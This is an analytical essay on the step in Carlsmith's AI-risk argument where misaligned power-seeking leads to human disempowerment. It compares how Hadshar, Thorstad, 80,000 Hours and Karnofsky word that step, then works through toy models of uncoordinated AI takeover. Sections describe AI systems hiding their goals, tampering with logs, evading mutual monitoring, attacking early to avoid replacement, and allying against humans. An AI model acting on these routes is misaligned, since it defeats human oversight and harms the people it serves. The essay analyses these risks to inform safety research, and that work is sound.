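Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, compresses Carlsmith's argument into four parts. Some AI systems will be capable enough to be dangerous, some of those will have misaligned goals, and some of the misaligned ones will seek power. The fourth part is that "this misaligned power-seeking will lead to permanent human disempowerment", which would be an existential catastrophe. Hadshar writes "lead to" where Carlsmith writes "scale", and doesn't specify whether one system causes the disempowerment, several together, or many separately.

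A footnote makes Hadshar's version harder to interpret. She starts from two pathways to existential catastrophe, misuse of AI and loss of control over it, which the British government chose as the focus of its 2023 AI Safety Summit. She places misaligned power-seeking under loss of control. She then notes that some scholars have pointed out a third pathway, "via multi-agent interactions", and gives references without describing it.

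Hadshar's main argument can apply to many systems as well as to one. For example, five rival systems that each lie and hack their way to more power fit every part of it. The cases that fit only the third category are presumably those where harm comes from how systems interact although none of them is seeking power, such as automated trading programs that cause a crash by reacting to one another's sales.

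The five rivals arguably belong in both categories, because each seeks power and the result also depends on how they treat each other. If the two categories are treated separately, people who study misaligned power-seeking might leave the interactions to multi-agent researchers, who might assume that misaligned power-seeking is someone else's subject.

Hadshar's review also gives little help in judging how likely the disempowerment step is, because it covers only the evidence for misalignment and power-seeking. She drew on published work, a database of examples and interviews with six AI researchers, none of whom was sceptical of existential risk from AI. She found strong evidence for specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its instructions but not their purpose. The evidence for power-seeking was mostly conceptual, and in 2023 she knew of no public example of misaligned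 power-seeking by an AI system. She judged the evidence for misalignment and power-seeking to be "concerning but inconclusive".

### How much power would each system have to want?

Thorstad's restatement of the argument doesn't specify how many systems are involved, but his objection seems to be about single agents. He accepts that something can be useful for many of an agent's goals without the agent being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people try to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most of us find the idea unappealing.

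He concludes that the power-seeking argument needs a very strong premise. Many kinds of intelligent agent would have to pursue power "to a degree that, if successful, would lead to" humanity's permanent disempowerment, and care so little about the consequences that they found this acceptable.

If one system has to disempower humanity alone, it is reasonable to require that it want to rule humanity. The requirement is weaker when many systems each take some power. If a thousand systems each took a thousandth of the world's power, none of them would have to want to rule humanity, or even consider it. A fishery can collapse because every boat takes a little more than its quota, even though no captain wants it to collapse. In the same way, each system might only need to take somewhat more power than people meant it to have, and resist giving it back.

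Thorstad's sentence could also describe what happens if all the agents succeed. On that reading, each agent could be much less ambitious. But his examples, the bank robber and the would-be world ruler, are about how ambitious a single agent is.

He still has a good reply. Many people have probably padded an expense claim, but they stop well short of bankrupting their employer. A thousand systems that each take slightly more than they should might likewise add up to an expensive nuisance. Anyone who argues that they would disempower humanity must explain why they would keep taking more after the harm to people had become obvious. Competition among the systems might be the reason, but the short versions of the argument don't include one.

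One piece of Thorstad's evidence applies much better to a single system that seizes control than to many systems that each take a little. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. Thorstad takes this as a sign that language models understand human values too well to pursue a badly specified goal regardless of the harm. But a system that refuses to do something monstrous might still keep more computing time than its task needs. Thorstad also only asked the model what it would do, which is weaker evidence than how it behaves when it has something to gain.

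Thorstad mentions Leonard Dung's 2024 argument for near-term human disempowerment as a related version of the argument. According to Thorstad, Dung counts a model as aligned if its goals, values or objective function match what its designers want, and as misaligned otherwise. This definition applies to one model at a time, so a thousand misaligned models could all have the same unwanted goal or a thousand different ones.

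Two AI systems can both be misaligned and still have different goals, which is easy to forget when people describe "misaligned AI" as a single group. So neither Dung's definition of misalignment nor Carlsmith's gives a reason to expect misaligned systems to form a coalition.

### Versions that rely on coordination

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, has a long introductory article on the subject that draws heavily on Carlsmith's report. In 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, the step becomes the claim that such systems "could successfully disempower humanity". "Could" is weaker than Carlsmith's "will", since something can be possible without being likely. The article then gives three ways it might happen:

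- One extremely intelligent system develops extraordinary abilities.
- A huge number of copies of a roughly human-level system coordinate.
- Different advanced systems "decide to unite against humanity".

Every route on this list involves either one dominant system or coordination, so the list leaves out the many-takers future. In the article, rivalry among AIs appears only after humanity has lost, when the systems might compete for resources or one might seize control of the others. In Carlsmith's five-year scenario, by contrast, the systems act separately throughout.

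80,000 Hours presents these as several ways one can imagine, so it may not mean the list to be complete. In a note, it directs readers to a separate article on gradual disempowerment, which it calls a related but distinct threat. Still, someone who read only the main article could easily conclude, as Aschenbrenner did, that a takeover requires either one system far ahead of the rest or a conspiracy. This is a fairly important omission for an introduction that relies so much on Carlsmith.

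The article discusses the army of copies at greatest length. In this scenario, a company runs perhaps hundreds of millions of AI workers, all copied from one model that has hidden its real goals, which the copies share. 80,000 Hours credits the idea to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

Karnofsky explicitly assumes coordination. He asks readers to suppose that humans keep building AI systems that "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". He leaves aside whether or why this would happen and asks who would win.

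His answer begins with a calculation. Suppose that training a human-level system takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run the system for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, so their number could keep growing.

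Karnofsky's calculation doesn't depend on the copies cooperating, but the rest of his story does. His AIs mostly behave themselves until they see a chance to act together, much as rebels avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. They then secure a "headquarters", a property where they can run servers and build equipment without people shutting them down, and AIs elsewhere coordinate with it. Without a common plan, some copies would probably try too early and get caught, which would warn people and give them a chance to respond.

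Karnofsky also considers the objection that a balance of power among AIs would protect people. He replies that it wouldn't help if the AIs had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate, because the total numbers and resources on each side would then decide the outcome. This resembles Carlsmith's use of "in aggregate", except that Karnofsky adds up the AIs' resources only if they would fight on the same side.

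When a reader asked why we should expect AIs to coordinate, Karnofsky replied that the question was outside the essay's scope and had no clear answer. But he thought that if developers built all the AIs in very similar ways, there was at least a reasonably high chance that the AIs would share many goals or find it easier to coordinate with each other than with humans.

The essay can therefore support only part of the case for disempowerment. The probability that AIs disempower humans through a coordinated attempt is the probability that they make one multiplied by the probability that it succeeds. Karnofsky argues that the chance of success could be high. If it is 90%, the probability of disempowerment by this route is 72% when the chance of an attempt is 80%, but only 18% when the chance of an attempt is 20%. Anyone who uses his essay to defend Carlsmith's step needs a separate argument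 about how likely a coordinated attempt is, or about what happens when AIs don't coordinate.

The table compares the wordings.

| Version | Words that matter | Who takes the power? |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, body of the 2021 report | "scale (in aggregate)" | One system, a coalition or an unorganised many |
| Carlsmith, abstract of the 2021 report | "this problem will scale" | Left open |
| Carlsmith's 2025 chapter, as Thorstad restates it | "This problem will scale" | Left open |
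| Alignment Newsletter | "which will eventually disempower humans" | Left open |
| Hadshar | "will lead to permanent human disempowerment" | Left open, with multi-agent interactions as a separate pathway |
| 80,000 Hours | "could successfully disempower humanity" | One system or a coalition, in the routes listed |
| Karnofsky | "coordinate with each other" | A coalition, by stipulation |

### Is Carlsmith's model monolithic?

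*Beyond Catastrophe*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Carlsmith of relying on "a monolithic conception of agency". If this meant that he imagines one giant machine, it would be wrong, because his website-click maximisers are separate systems with conflicting goals, and people lose power to them anyway. Some of the essay's language suggests that reading. Its summary of his argument ends with "an uncorrected, misaligned APS system" disempowering humanity, and it compares his scenario to Control, the rogue AI in *Star Trek: Discovery*.

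*Beyond Catastrophe* says Carlsmith may have overlooked "diverse cognitive architectures" that could produce cooperative rather than competitive behaviour. This objection seems to be about how AI systems work internally. The essay raises it in the abstract and conclusion, but never describes such an architecture or explains why it would make a system cooperative.

Carlsmith's definition of an APS system places few limits on architecture. His automated chief executive is a chain of narrow models, and it qualifies because of what the models can do together. If another design reliably produced systems that didn't seek power, we would have good reason to doubt his third or fourth premise. It would matter less to the fifth, which is about worlds where some systems have already sought power and done enormous damage.

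A general tendency to cooperate could make disempowerment less or more likely, depending on whom the systems cooperate with. An AI that readily cooperates with people might report a rival's attempt to escape, while one that readily cooperates with other AIs might help the rival hide it.

A stronger objection is that Carlsmith gives the disempowerment step a single probability, 40%, although the worlds it covers could contain very different mixtures of systems. Misaligned systems could do a trillion dollars of damage whether they made up ten of a hundred systems or ninety. People would probably find it much easier to recover in the first world, where most of the AI systems would be helping them. Carlsmith discusses aligned systems as a possible defence, but his estimate has to average over both worlds.

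*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether one AI system or several will dominate, shows that Carlsmith's definitions don't require this. It borrows his concepts of agentic planning and strategic awareness, treats the number of dominant systems as a separate question, and suggests that multipolar worlds tend to be safer. If so, a single figure could hide a large difference. For example, someone who thought unipolar and multipolar worlds equally likely, and put the chance of disempowerment at 60% in unipolar worlds and 20% in multipolar ones, would also report 40%.

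## How could misaligned systems disempower people without acting together?

Many misaligned systems might seek power separately, often against one another. Carlsmith thinks people could lose control of the future this way, but he only sketches how. Four things probably have to be true for this to happen.

| What the uncoordinated case needs | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Most of the most capable AI systems are misaligned. | People have aligned systems of similar strength, which can compete for the same work and help contain the others. |
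| The misaligned systems drive most economic and technical growth, and keep what they gain. | Human owners collect the gains, even if they do almost none of the work. |
| People can't compete, even with the AI tools they still control. | People remain one power among several. |
| People never reverse the loss. | The period may be terrible, but the disempowerment isn't permanent. |

The first two build on the conditions under which Carlsmith called the human position "tenuous", and none of the four requires an agreement between AI systems. Much of the argument depends on the words "keep what they gain", which are easy to overlook.

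*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls disempowerment permanent when humanity has lost both its influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to restore it. The paper adds that delegation alone doesn't qualify. A government that lets AI systems run its tax office still has its power if it can overrule them, replace them or go back to human staff.

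### Rivals that outgrow people

Suppose misaligned AI systems hold 10% of the world's productive assets, such as factories, mines, robots and data centres, and people hold the other 90%. The AI systems' assets grow by 30% a year and people's by 3%. After t years, the human share is

H(t) = (0.9 × 1.03ᵗ) ÷ (0.9 × 1.03ᵗ + 0.1 × 1.30ᵗ).

People's share falls below 1% once the AI systems own more than 99 times as much as people do. The AI systems start with one ninth as much, and the ratio grows by a factor of 1.30 ÷ 1.03, or about 1.262, every year. It therefore passes 99 when 1.262ᵗ exceeds 9 × 99 = 891, which takes about 29 years. People's share falls below half after about 9 years and below a tenth after about 19.

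As with the five rivals earlier, only the AI systems' total holding matters, so it could belong to one system or to a thousand that undercut and sabotage each other. Rivalry helps people if it wastes the systems' resources. If fighting each other slowed the growth of the systems' assets to 10% a year, people's share would take about 103 years to fall below 1%.

People in this example get richer, owning about 2.4 times as much after 29 years as at the start. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, an essay on the economics of delegation, quotes a comparison with China, whose rise makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it ends in conflict. The same passage says that people would still have a problem, because they care about their share of influence over the future as well as their wealth.

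The 30% figure is high, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites economists' models in which the economy grows by more than 20% a year, which would be unprecedented, once AI can do 30–40% of valuable tasks. That rate is for the whole economy, which in the example grows by 5.7% in the first year and approaches 30% annual growth only as the AI systems come to own nearly everything.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) describe a similar outcome in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. Most of the paper is about sharing wealth among people after AI can do every economically valuable task better than humans can. In one scenario, AI systems control the proceeds of their own work and build up capital alongside people. The systems respect human property rights throughout, yet the AI-owned share of physical capital tends towards 100%. The paper doesn't estimate how long this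 would take. It treats AI-owned capital as a single fraction, so the result, like the example, doesn't depend on how many AI owners there are.

The example ends badly because the gap in growth rates never closes. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described a milder case, which a reader quotes in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. In it, unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on gaining future influence, while people spend only a tenth of theirs that way. The AI ends up with 1 ÷ (1 + 9.9), or roughly 10%, of the influence. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage, which a human majority might reverse by taxing savers. If people can use their assets as productively as the AI systems do, they lose some influence and then keep the rest. They lose nearly all of it only if they use their assets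 less productively year after year, which is the third condition in the table.

People could also change the rules. Suppose governments tax the AI systems' returns at 50% and people invest all the proceeds. AI assets then grow by 15% a year, and people receive an amount equal to 15% of those assets. If h is the ratio of human to AI assets, it settles where

h = (1.03h + 0.15) ÷ 1.15,

which gives h = 1.25. People would keep about 56% of all assets indefinitely. A 10% tax would leave them with about 11%. They have to invest the money, though. If they spent it all, the 50% tax would only put off the fall below 1% until about year 62.

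This may be a reason to prefer universal basic capital to a cash payment, which people might spend. Universal basic capital is Growiec and colleagues' term for giving everyone a right to a share of capital income. They say people mustn't be able to sell their shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. They also expect capital to move abroad unless countries cooperate on taxing it, and companies run by AI could presumably move too.

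Ownership law could prevent the problem. If AI systems can't own anything, all the growth belongs to people. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critical response to the Kulveit paper, argues that this will happen by default. Competition gives an owner a reason to let AI systems run a business without supervision, but no reason to let them keep the profits.

But legal ownership may not give people much control. Growiec and colleagues mention AI systems that work through human "puppets" or sign contracts on behalf of their parent companies. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Christiano imagines investors who own more and more on paper while their AI advisers manipulate them into believing their money is having the effects they wanted.

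People could also stop the process by shutting down all the AI systems, but doing so after 19 years would idle nine tenths of the world's productive assets. Disabling half of the systems' assets once would delay the fall of people's share below 1% by only about three years, because the ratio of AI to human assets doubles in that time. People would have to repeat this every three years to keep their share from shrinking.

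The arithmetic alone does not make the loss permanent. In year 5, people still own about 74% of everything and could probably impose whatever tax they liked. In year 25, they own less than 3%, but they might still be able to impose taxes if they controlled the courts and the police, which is how governments today can tax people far richer than any official. If misaligned systems were also doing the work of the courts and the police, people would probably have no way to regain what they had lost.

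### Small losses that nobody reverses

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that "marginal uncoordinated power-seeking from many AI systems" could disempower people, and calls this possibility understudied. Carlsmith had similarly suggested to Aschenbrenner that modest, unrelated losses could add up if people learned to live with each one.

People can keep some of their power without stopping every grab for it, but only if they keep recovering what they have lost. Suppose that misaligned systems make 200 grabs for power a year, each taking 0.1% of the world's power, and people quickly reverse 90% of them. People still lose 2 percentage points a year and have nothing left after 50 years. If they also recover 5% of all their outstanding losses each year, the total loss stops growing at 40%, because they then recover 2 points a year, as much as they lose. If they recover 20% a year,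 it stops at 10%.

Carlsmith gives reasons for optimism. The recalls and new laws that follow a serious incident may make the next system easier to correct. Countries have largely avoided human cloning, and he says that in 1950 he would have predicted more proliferation and use of nuclear weapons than the world had seen by 2021.

Carlsmith also describes ways correction could fail. Misaligned systems may keep behaving well long after deployment, so people would see nothing to correct. People may also understand a problem and still fail to solve it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus on climate change by the 1980s, but emissions kept rising. Carlsmith admits the comparison is imperfect, partly because harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its source.

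This is probably the least permanent of the ways people might lose power, because each loss is small and people have time to learn from it. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* makes this argument about slow risks in general, and adds that people could use powerful AI to help respond. That help is much less reliable if most of the best systems are misaligned. Small losses can also become permanent if people come to depend on the systems that cause them. A hospital network might know that its scheduling system was diverting money and still be unable to run for a day without it.

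### A cascade without an agreement

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano describes a much faster route. He imagines a world where AI systems run the warehouses, data centres and investment firms, write most of the code and would fight any war. They also do most of the work of monitoring each other, because people can't follow what is happening. If one system misbehaves, the others will usually stop it or alert people.

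A misaligned system has good reason to cooperate with people as long as it expects the other systems to. If it expects them to rebel, rebelling too is much less risky. Christiano compares this to a revolt or a coup. There are two equilibria, where no one gains by changing course alone. In one, every system cooperates and people stay in charge, and in the other, no system cooperates.

Carlsmith's rule for when a system should seek power shows how one failure could lead to the next. Suppose again that a system values gaining power at 100, a failed attempt at −100 and continued good behaviour at 50. With a 60% chance of success, trying is worth 20, less than behaving, so it behaves. Then an unrelated AI system goes wrong and knocks out a power grid, along with some of the monitoring. If that raises the chance of success to 80%, trying is worth 60 and the system should go ahead. It should also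 go ahead if its chance stays at 60% but the disruption cuts the value of behaving from 50 to 10, perhaps because the company it works for is collapsing. Its attempt then causes more disruption, which may be enough to lead a more cautious system to try too.

Carlsmith makes the same point briefly in his 2021 report. He writes that a system may cooperate for years, until other misaligned systems have disrupted civilisation so much that cooperating no longer seems its best option. The systems don't have to plan a rebellion together, and they might all have different goals.

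In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects training to produce some systems that seek influence, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. At first, these systems make themselves useful. Eventually, people depend on automation so heavily that they couldn't recover if many systems failed for related reasons. He thinks a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack would then probably set off the catastrophe, since that would be the first moment when recovery was impossible.

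Only part of this cascade comes from AI systems acting strategically. As the disruption spreads, other AI systems malfunction because conditions differ from those in their training, and frightened people make mistakes. A power company's AI system might shut off a region's electricity in an attempt to seize control, or because it had never seen demand collapse so quickly, and the region's hospitals would lose power in either case.

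Whether a cascade belongs in the uncoordinated case is debatable. In his talk, Christiano says that systems might also deliberately signal to one another that the time is right, which would be active collaboration. Even without signals, each system acts on what it expects the others to do. That would be coordination under Carlsmith's 2025 definition, but not under a stricter one.

Of the routes in this section, the cascade has the strongest case for being permanent, although Christiano partly assumes this by having the systems wait until people can't recover. Afterwards, he writes in *What failure looks like*, people share the world with influence-seeking systems that are probably too sophisticated to get rid of. He also describes a version with no visible disaster, in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces don't follow it. The leaders try to respond, but they have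 to do so through the same kind of system.

Some systems would presumably act too early, which would warn people. Christiano worries about how developers would respond. If they train their systems on examples of failed power grabs, the systems may learn not to seize power, or they may learn not to try anything small. He can't say which is more likely. He calls his talk's conclusions speculative, with chances in the tens of per cent. He also thought people would probably have been fine if every deep-learning system that existed at the time had turned against them at once.

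### People caught in the middle

AI systems might also hurt people while fighting each other. Growiec and colleagues point out that a fast-growing AI economy may run short of energy, land and minerals. They mainly have in mind conflict between AI systems and people, but rival AI systems would need the same resources. Two of them might attack each other's power stations, ports and data centres. People would also be using many of these, so they could lose electricity even if neither system intended to harm them.

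A war that AI systems could survive might be much worse for humans. Carlsmith notes that AI systems could restore themselves from backups, would be immune to biological weapons and might not need the conditions that keep people alive. He lists indifference to food, water, air and climate as a threat to people, as well as deliberate attacks on them. People would have some advantages, such as infrastructure designed for human use, but the fighting would destroy some of that infrastructure.

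Still, a disaster of this kind isn't necessarily permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why people living in very different circumstances around the world would all fail to adapt. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment should also explain why the survivors couldn't rebuild their institutions. When two armies fight over a city, its civilians can lose nearly everything and still rebuild it within a generation, but whether they govern it depends on who occupies it afterwards. If the AI systems wreck each other, people may even get an opportunity they didn't have before. The loss becomes permanent if at least one system survives largely intact, or if nobody is left to rebuild.

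*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests that in the worst case, people could shelter in a bunker while their AI delegates competed fiercely above ground, then take control of whatever the delegates had won. This assumes that the delegates are aligned, because a misaligned delegate that won would have little reason to hand over its gains.

### Disempowerment with no power-seeking at all

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. Institutions have tended to serve people partly because they needed people to work, fight, pay taxes and make decisions. If AI does these things better, that need goes away. For example, a government that gets its money from taxing AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want, as is already the case in some oil-rich states.

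Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises how the paper applies this idea to three parts of society. In the economy, AI replaces human workers and then managers. In culture, AI-generated material crowds out what people make and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, AI runs the state as an efficient bureaucracy with little room for democratic participation. Losses in one area make the others harder to defend, since people without economic power find it harder to influence politics, and a government that doesn't need them may not protect what they own.

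People might lose power while keeping their formal rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for corporations run by AI, answers worries about gradual disempowerment partly by saying that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The Kulveit paper warns that those powers could remain in law but stop having much effect. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system could produce the same result while pursuing a correctly specified goal of human welfare, by leaving people with a veto in name only.

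An outcome like this counts towards Carlsmith's estimate only if it involves misaligned power-seeking. His fourth premise is that some systems seek power in unintended ways, so it is false if none does, however little power people end up with. The asset example fits his argument if the AI systems got their 10% by fraud. It probably doesn't if legislators deliberately gave them property rights and the systems never sought more than the law intended them to have, even though the human share falls below 1% in the same year in both cases.

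His premises therefore give only a lower bound on the chance of permanent human disempowerment:

P(disempowerment) = P(premises 1 to 5 all hold) + P(disempowerment happens some other way).

With Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, the first term is 5.4%. If someone thought there was a further 3% chance of disempowerment by 2070 without any misaligned power-seeking, their total would be 8.4%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his own total, but he explains in a footnote that this excludes any scenario that doesn't centre on misaligned power-seeking.

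A lower bound on disempowerment isn't necessarily a lower bound on existential catastrophe. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that many forms of it would fall well short of catastrophe. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses "disempowerment" for something milder still. It studies real-life chatbot use, including cases where relying on a chatbot leads someone to act against their own values. It treats the outcome in the Kulveit paper as more permanent, structural and pervasive, but suggests the two may be linked. If teams of people and AI drift away from human values but outcompete everyone else, important work may drift away from those values too.

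Critics mostly doubt that *everyone* would lose power. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in charge. Some people will own the AI companies and lead the most powerful governments. If alignment works, they can ask a truthful AI whether they are about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. The post's guess is that all humans losing power despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

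A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* raised a similar objection, asking how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, since today's shareholders often have no idea what their companies are doing and still get paid. A co-author replied that people could be seriously disempowered even if the safeguards the commenter had listed didn't break down completely, and that limits on AI rights would probably fail first. The co-author also said they studied gradual disempowerment partly because it could make an AI takeover more likely, and agreed that the paper hadn't developed this connection much.

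Jedlička's sociological objection is that the feedback loops in these scenarios all make things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In reality, people who are losing their jobs and influence organise, and their movements provoke counter-movements. Some countries might restrict AI while others embrace it. Jedlička expects society's path to branch, reverse or change suddenly, but doesn't claim that it would always end well.

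These objections seem strongest when AI is either well aligned or badly misaligned. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* tries to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment when AI is somewhere in between. It imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of others adapting their models. The AI systems flatter their users and spend some resources on worthless projects of their own, but they don't want to rule anybody. People who tolerate this get ahead of those who don't, and gradually adopt beliefs that justify it. The author found this scenario more convincing than expected. It still might not last, because people would meanwhile be using millions of AI systems to work on alignment, and the systems might become either much better aligned or openly dangerous.

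It is hard to show that this kind of disempowerment would be permanent. No AI system is fighting to keep people out of power, so people could in principle take it back whenever enough of them wanted to. They would need to notice what had happened, agree that it was bad and find institutions that still responded to them. Noticing and agreeing might be the hardest steps if AI had shaped people's beliefs for a generation.

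### Could people share power instead?

If people keep 56% of all assets by taxing AI systems, they are sharing power with those systems, and the disempowerment step is false for as long as that lasts. The compromises Carlsmith considers might also confine misaligned systems to a limited domain, or end a stand-off with a system that controls weapons so powerful that continuing to fight would be extremely destructive.

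He doesn't analyse these arrangements in depth, but he thinks a world that needed one would probably already be in a "quite dire" situation. He also doubts that they would be stable. Under the tax, for example, every AI system that pays would be better off each year without it.

Even a small annual risk adds up. A power-sharing arrangement with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has only about a 13% chance of lasting a century. With an annual risk of 0.1%, the chance is about 90%. But people might find a safe way to remove the misaligned systems before the arrangement collapses. If they had a 3% chance of doing so each year, and the systems had a 2% chance of breaking the deal, people would succeed first about 60% of the time.

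## Would rival misaligned systems check one another or join against people?

Aschenbrenner sees human society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep each other in line. In his 2021 review, he described China as a very misaligned agent that has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, commands the world's second-largest military and probably seeks power. He worried about China but expected competition to contain it. He said something similar about Amazon, whose aims differ from society's but which society still steers towards useful ends. He expected the same forces to contain misaligned AI.

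But China and Amazon are made up of people, as are the rivals that keep them in check, so any balance they reach includes people, unlike a balance among the click-maximising systems in Carlsmith's reply. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) makes this point against the hope in the book *Gaming the Future* that a variety of AIs will recreate the checks and balances of the American constitution. The post argues that the AIs might check one another and still act as an unchecked government towards humans.

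### What people gain from competition

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out how much competition could be worth to people. Let θ be the fraction of its output that an AI could still produce without human help. If several AIs that care nothing for people compete for their cooperation, they will bid up the human share of resources to

1 − θ.

An AI that would lose 30% of its output without people will offer them at most 30%, because it would do better alone if it paid more. If it would lose only 5%, it will offer at most 5%. Competition among AIs raises the price of what people supply, but only up to this limit. Once θ reaches 1, an AI would lose nothing without people, so people get nothing by this route, however many AIs are bidding.

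Mohseni assumes that AIs will become more independent as they become more capable, and doesn't try to prove it. As Mohseni allows, people might also live well on 5% of a vastly larger economy, though they would have little influence over the rest.

People compete with each other too. Mohseni shows that if several identical human groups can supply the same input, the AIs can play them off against each other until each group gets no more than it would have had without a deal. A small group that controls something irreplaceable, such as the supply of advanced chips, would do much better, but everyone else would then depend on how that group treated them.

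*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) finds that people who can't punish an AI for stealing from them still have some protection if they can move to a rival AI's territory, because the AI they might leave has a reason to take less. Peasants who could run away to another lord's land had a similar advantage. But lords could agree to return each other's runaways, and AIs could presumably do the same. Such an agreement would remove most of the protection, and it is much less ambitious than a joint rebellion.

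Some optimists think an economy of misaligned agents could still serve people. Adam Smith observed that bakers feed us because they want to earn a living. If thousands of AI-run firms competed for customers, a freight company that spent its profits on a private army would lose business to rivals that spent theirs on faster delivery. Those rivals would also have property to protect, and so a reason to help the police.

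This depends on the firms really being separate. A few misaligned models might run most of them, and instances of one model might have the same goal. Property law might also protect the firms from each other without protecting people, just as it protects farmers from cattle theft without protecting the cattle. Pensioners are a reasonable counterexample, since they keep their property after they stop working. But the people who uphold pensioners' rights expect to grow old themselves, and many have elderly parents. AI systems would have neither reason to protect people's property, though they might still hesitate to take it if doing so made their own look less secure.

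### Would rivals expose each other?

Aschenbrenner thought it would be fairly easy to tell one AI to fight another, for example by countering its hacking or disinformation. Carlsmith wasn't sure where this confidence came from. A misaligned system will try to seize power in some circumstances, so its operators would have to control its opportunities and incentives carefully, which is close to solving the alignment problem. They would also want their system to win, so they would have a reason to give it more computing power and freedom to act. That could leave it better able to seize power itself once the fight was over.

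Aschenbrenner also suggested that the US Navy could stop shipments of computer chips to a rogue AI, or that missiles could destroy its data centres. Carlsmith agreed that focusing on computing power would help. But training uses most of the computing power, so an already trained system might be dangerous with only a modest share of the world's chips. It could also buy or steal access to chips, or persuade people to provide it.

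A rival could help without fighting, by telling people what another system is planning, but people would then have to decide which system to believe. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by a forecasting group, the American government orders two leading models to investigate each other. One is aligned and correctly concludes that the other is dangerous. The dangerous one has already tampered with its own logs and casts suspicion on its accuser. The officials find the results ambiguous. They eventually shut the dangerous model down, but by then Chinese hackers have stolen a copy with the model's secret help.

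Mohseni also models what happens when AIs monitor each other. Suppose aligned systems leave 20% of their resources to people and misaligned ones leave nothing. Systems that keep more grow faster, so the misaligned ones will spread unless they lose more than 20% to punishment on average. If monitors catch half of them and take away 80% of what they have, the average loss is 40%, and they die out. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, detection gets worse as misalignment spreads. The tipping point is

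z = 1 − 0.2 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.5,

where z is the misaligned share of the population. Below one half, misaligned systems die out, and above it they take over. If even an entirely aligned set of monitors would catch only 30% of offenders, the tipping point drops to about 17%.

This calculation assumes that misaligned monitors catch nobody. Aschenbrenner would presumably object that they might be happy to report a rival. If they did so as reliably as aligned monitors, there would be no tipping point, and the average loss would stay at 40% however far misalignment spread. The result therefore depends heavily on whether rivals would report each other, which the model can't be used to determine.

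### Would rivalry make them attack too early?

An AI with rivals may have to act before it is likely to defeat humanity. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of defeating humanity today and would then have to fight one equally strong rival for control. Its overall chance of ending up in charge is 2% ÷ 2, or 1%. If its chance against humanity doubles every year while the number of equally strong contenders grows by half, its overall chance rises to about 4% after five years, so it should wait. If its chance against humanity grows by half each year while the number of contenders doubles, its overall chance falls to about 0.2% after five years, so it should act now.

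The second case might produce a series of weak attacks that people could learn from. A model whose developers are about to replace it would be in a similar position, since its successor may have different goals.

However, a 1% chance of success is a bad bet for any system that gets something out of behaving well. Under Carlsmith's rule for when an AI should seek power, only a system with almost nothing to lose would take it. The example also assumes the winner takes everything, so rivals can't agree to share. And Carlsmith suspects few systems could frighten the world into a moratorium without also being able to win.

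Rivalry could also hurt people directly. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) points out that one of two misaligned systems might confront humans first, perhaps seizing resources, to gain an advantage over the other. Early attacks are reassuring when the attackers are weak, but if they are already strong enough to win, a race between them leaves people with less time.

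### Why rivals might join forces

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues the opposite, that such systems would join against people. Suppose several AIs are about equally capable, and people plan to stay in control by playing them off against each other. Although the AIs have no loyalty to one another, they all want resources that people hold, and they would collectively do better by taking those resources and dividing them.

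Two misaligned AIs might prefer to divide resources rather than fight over them, even if one AI was stronger. Suppose A would win a war against B two times out of three, but the war would destroy 30% of the resources. On average, A would end up with about 47% of the original amount and B with about 23%. If they split the resources two to one without fighting, they would get 67% and 33%. Both would be better off, provided they agree on who would probably win and can trust each other to keep to the split.

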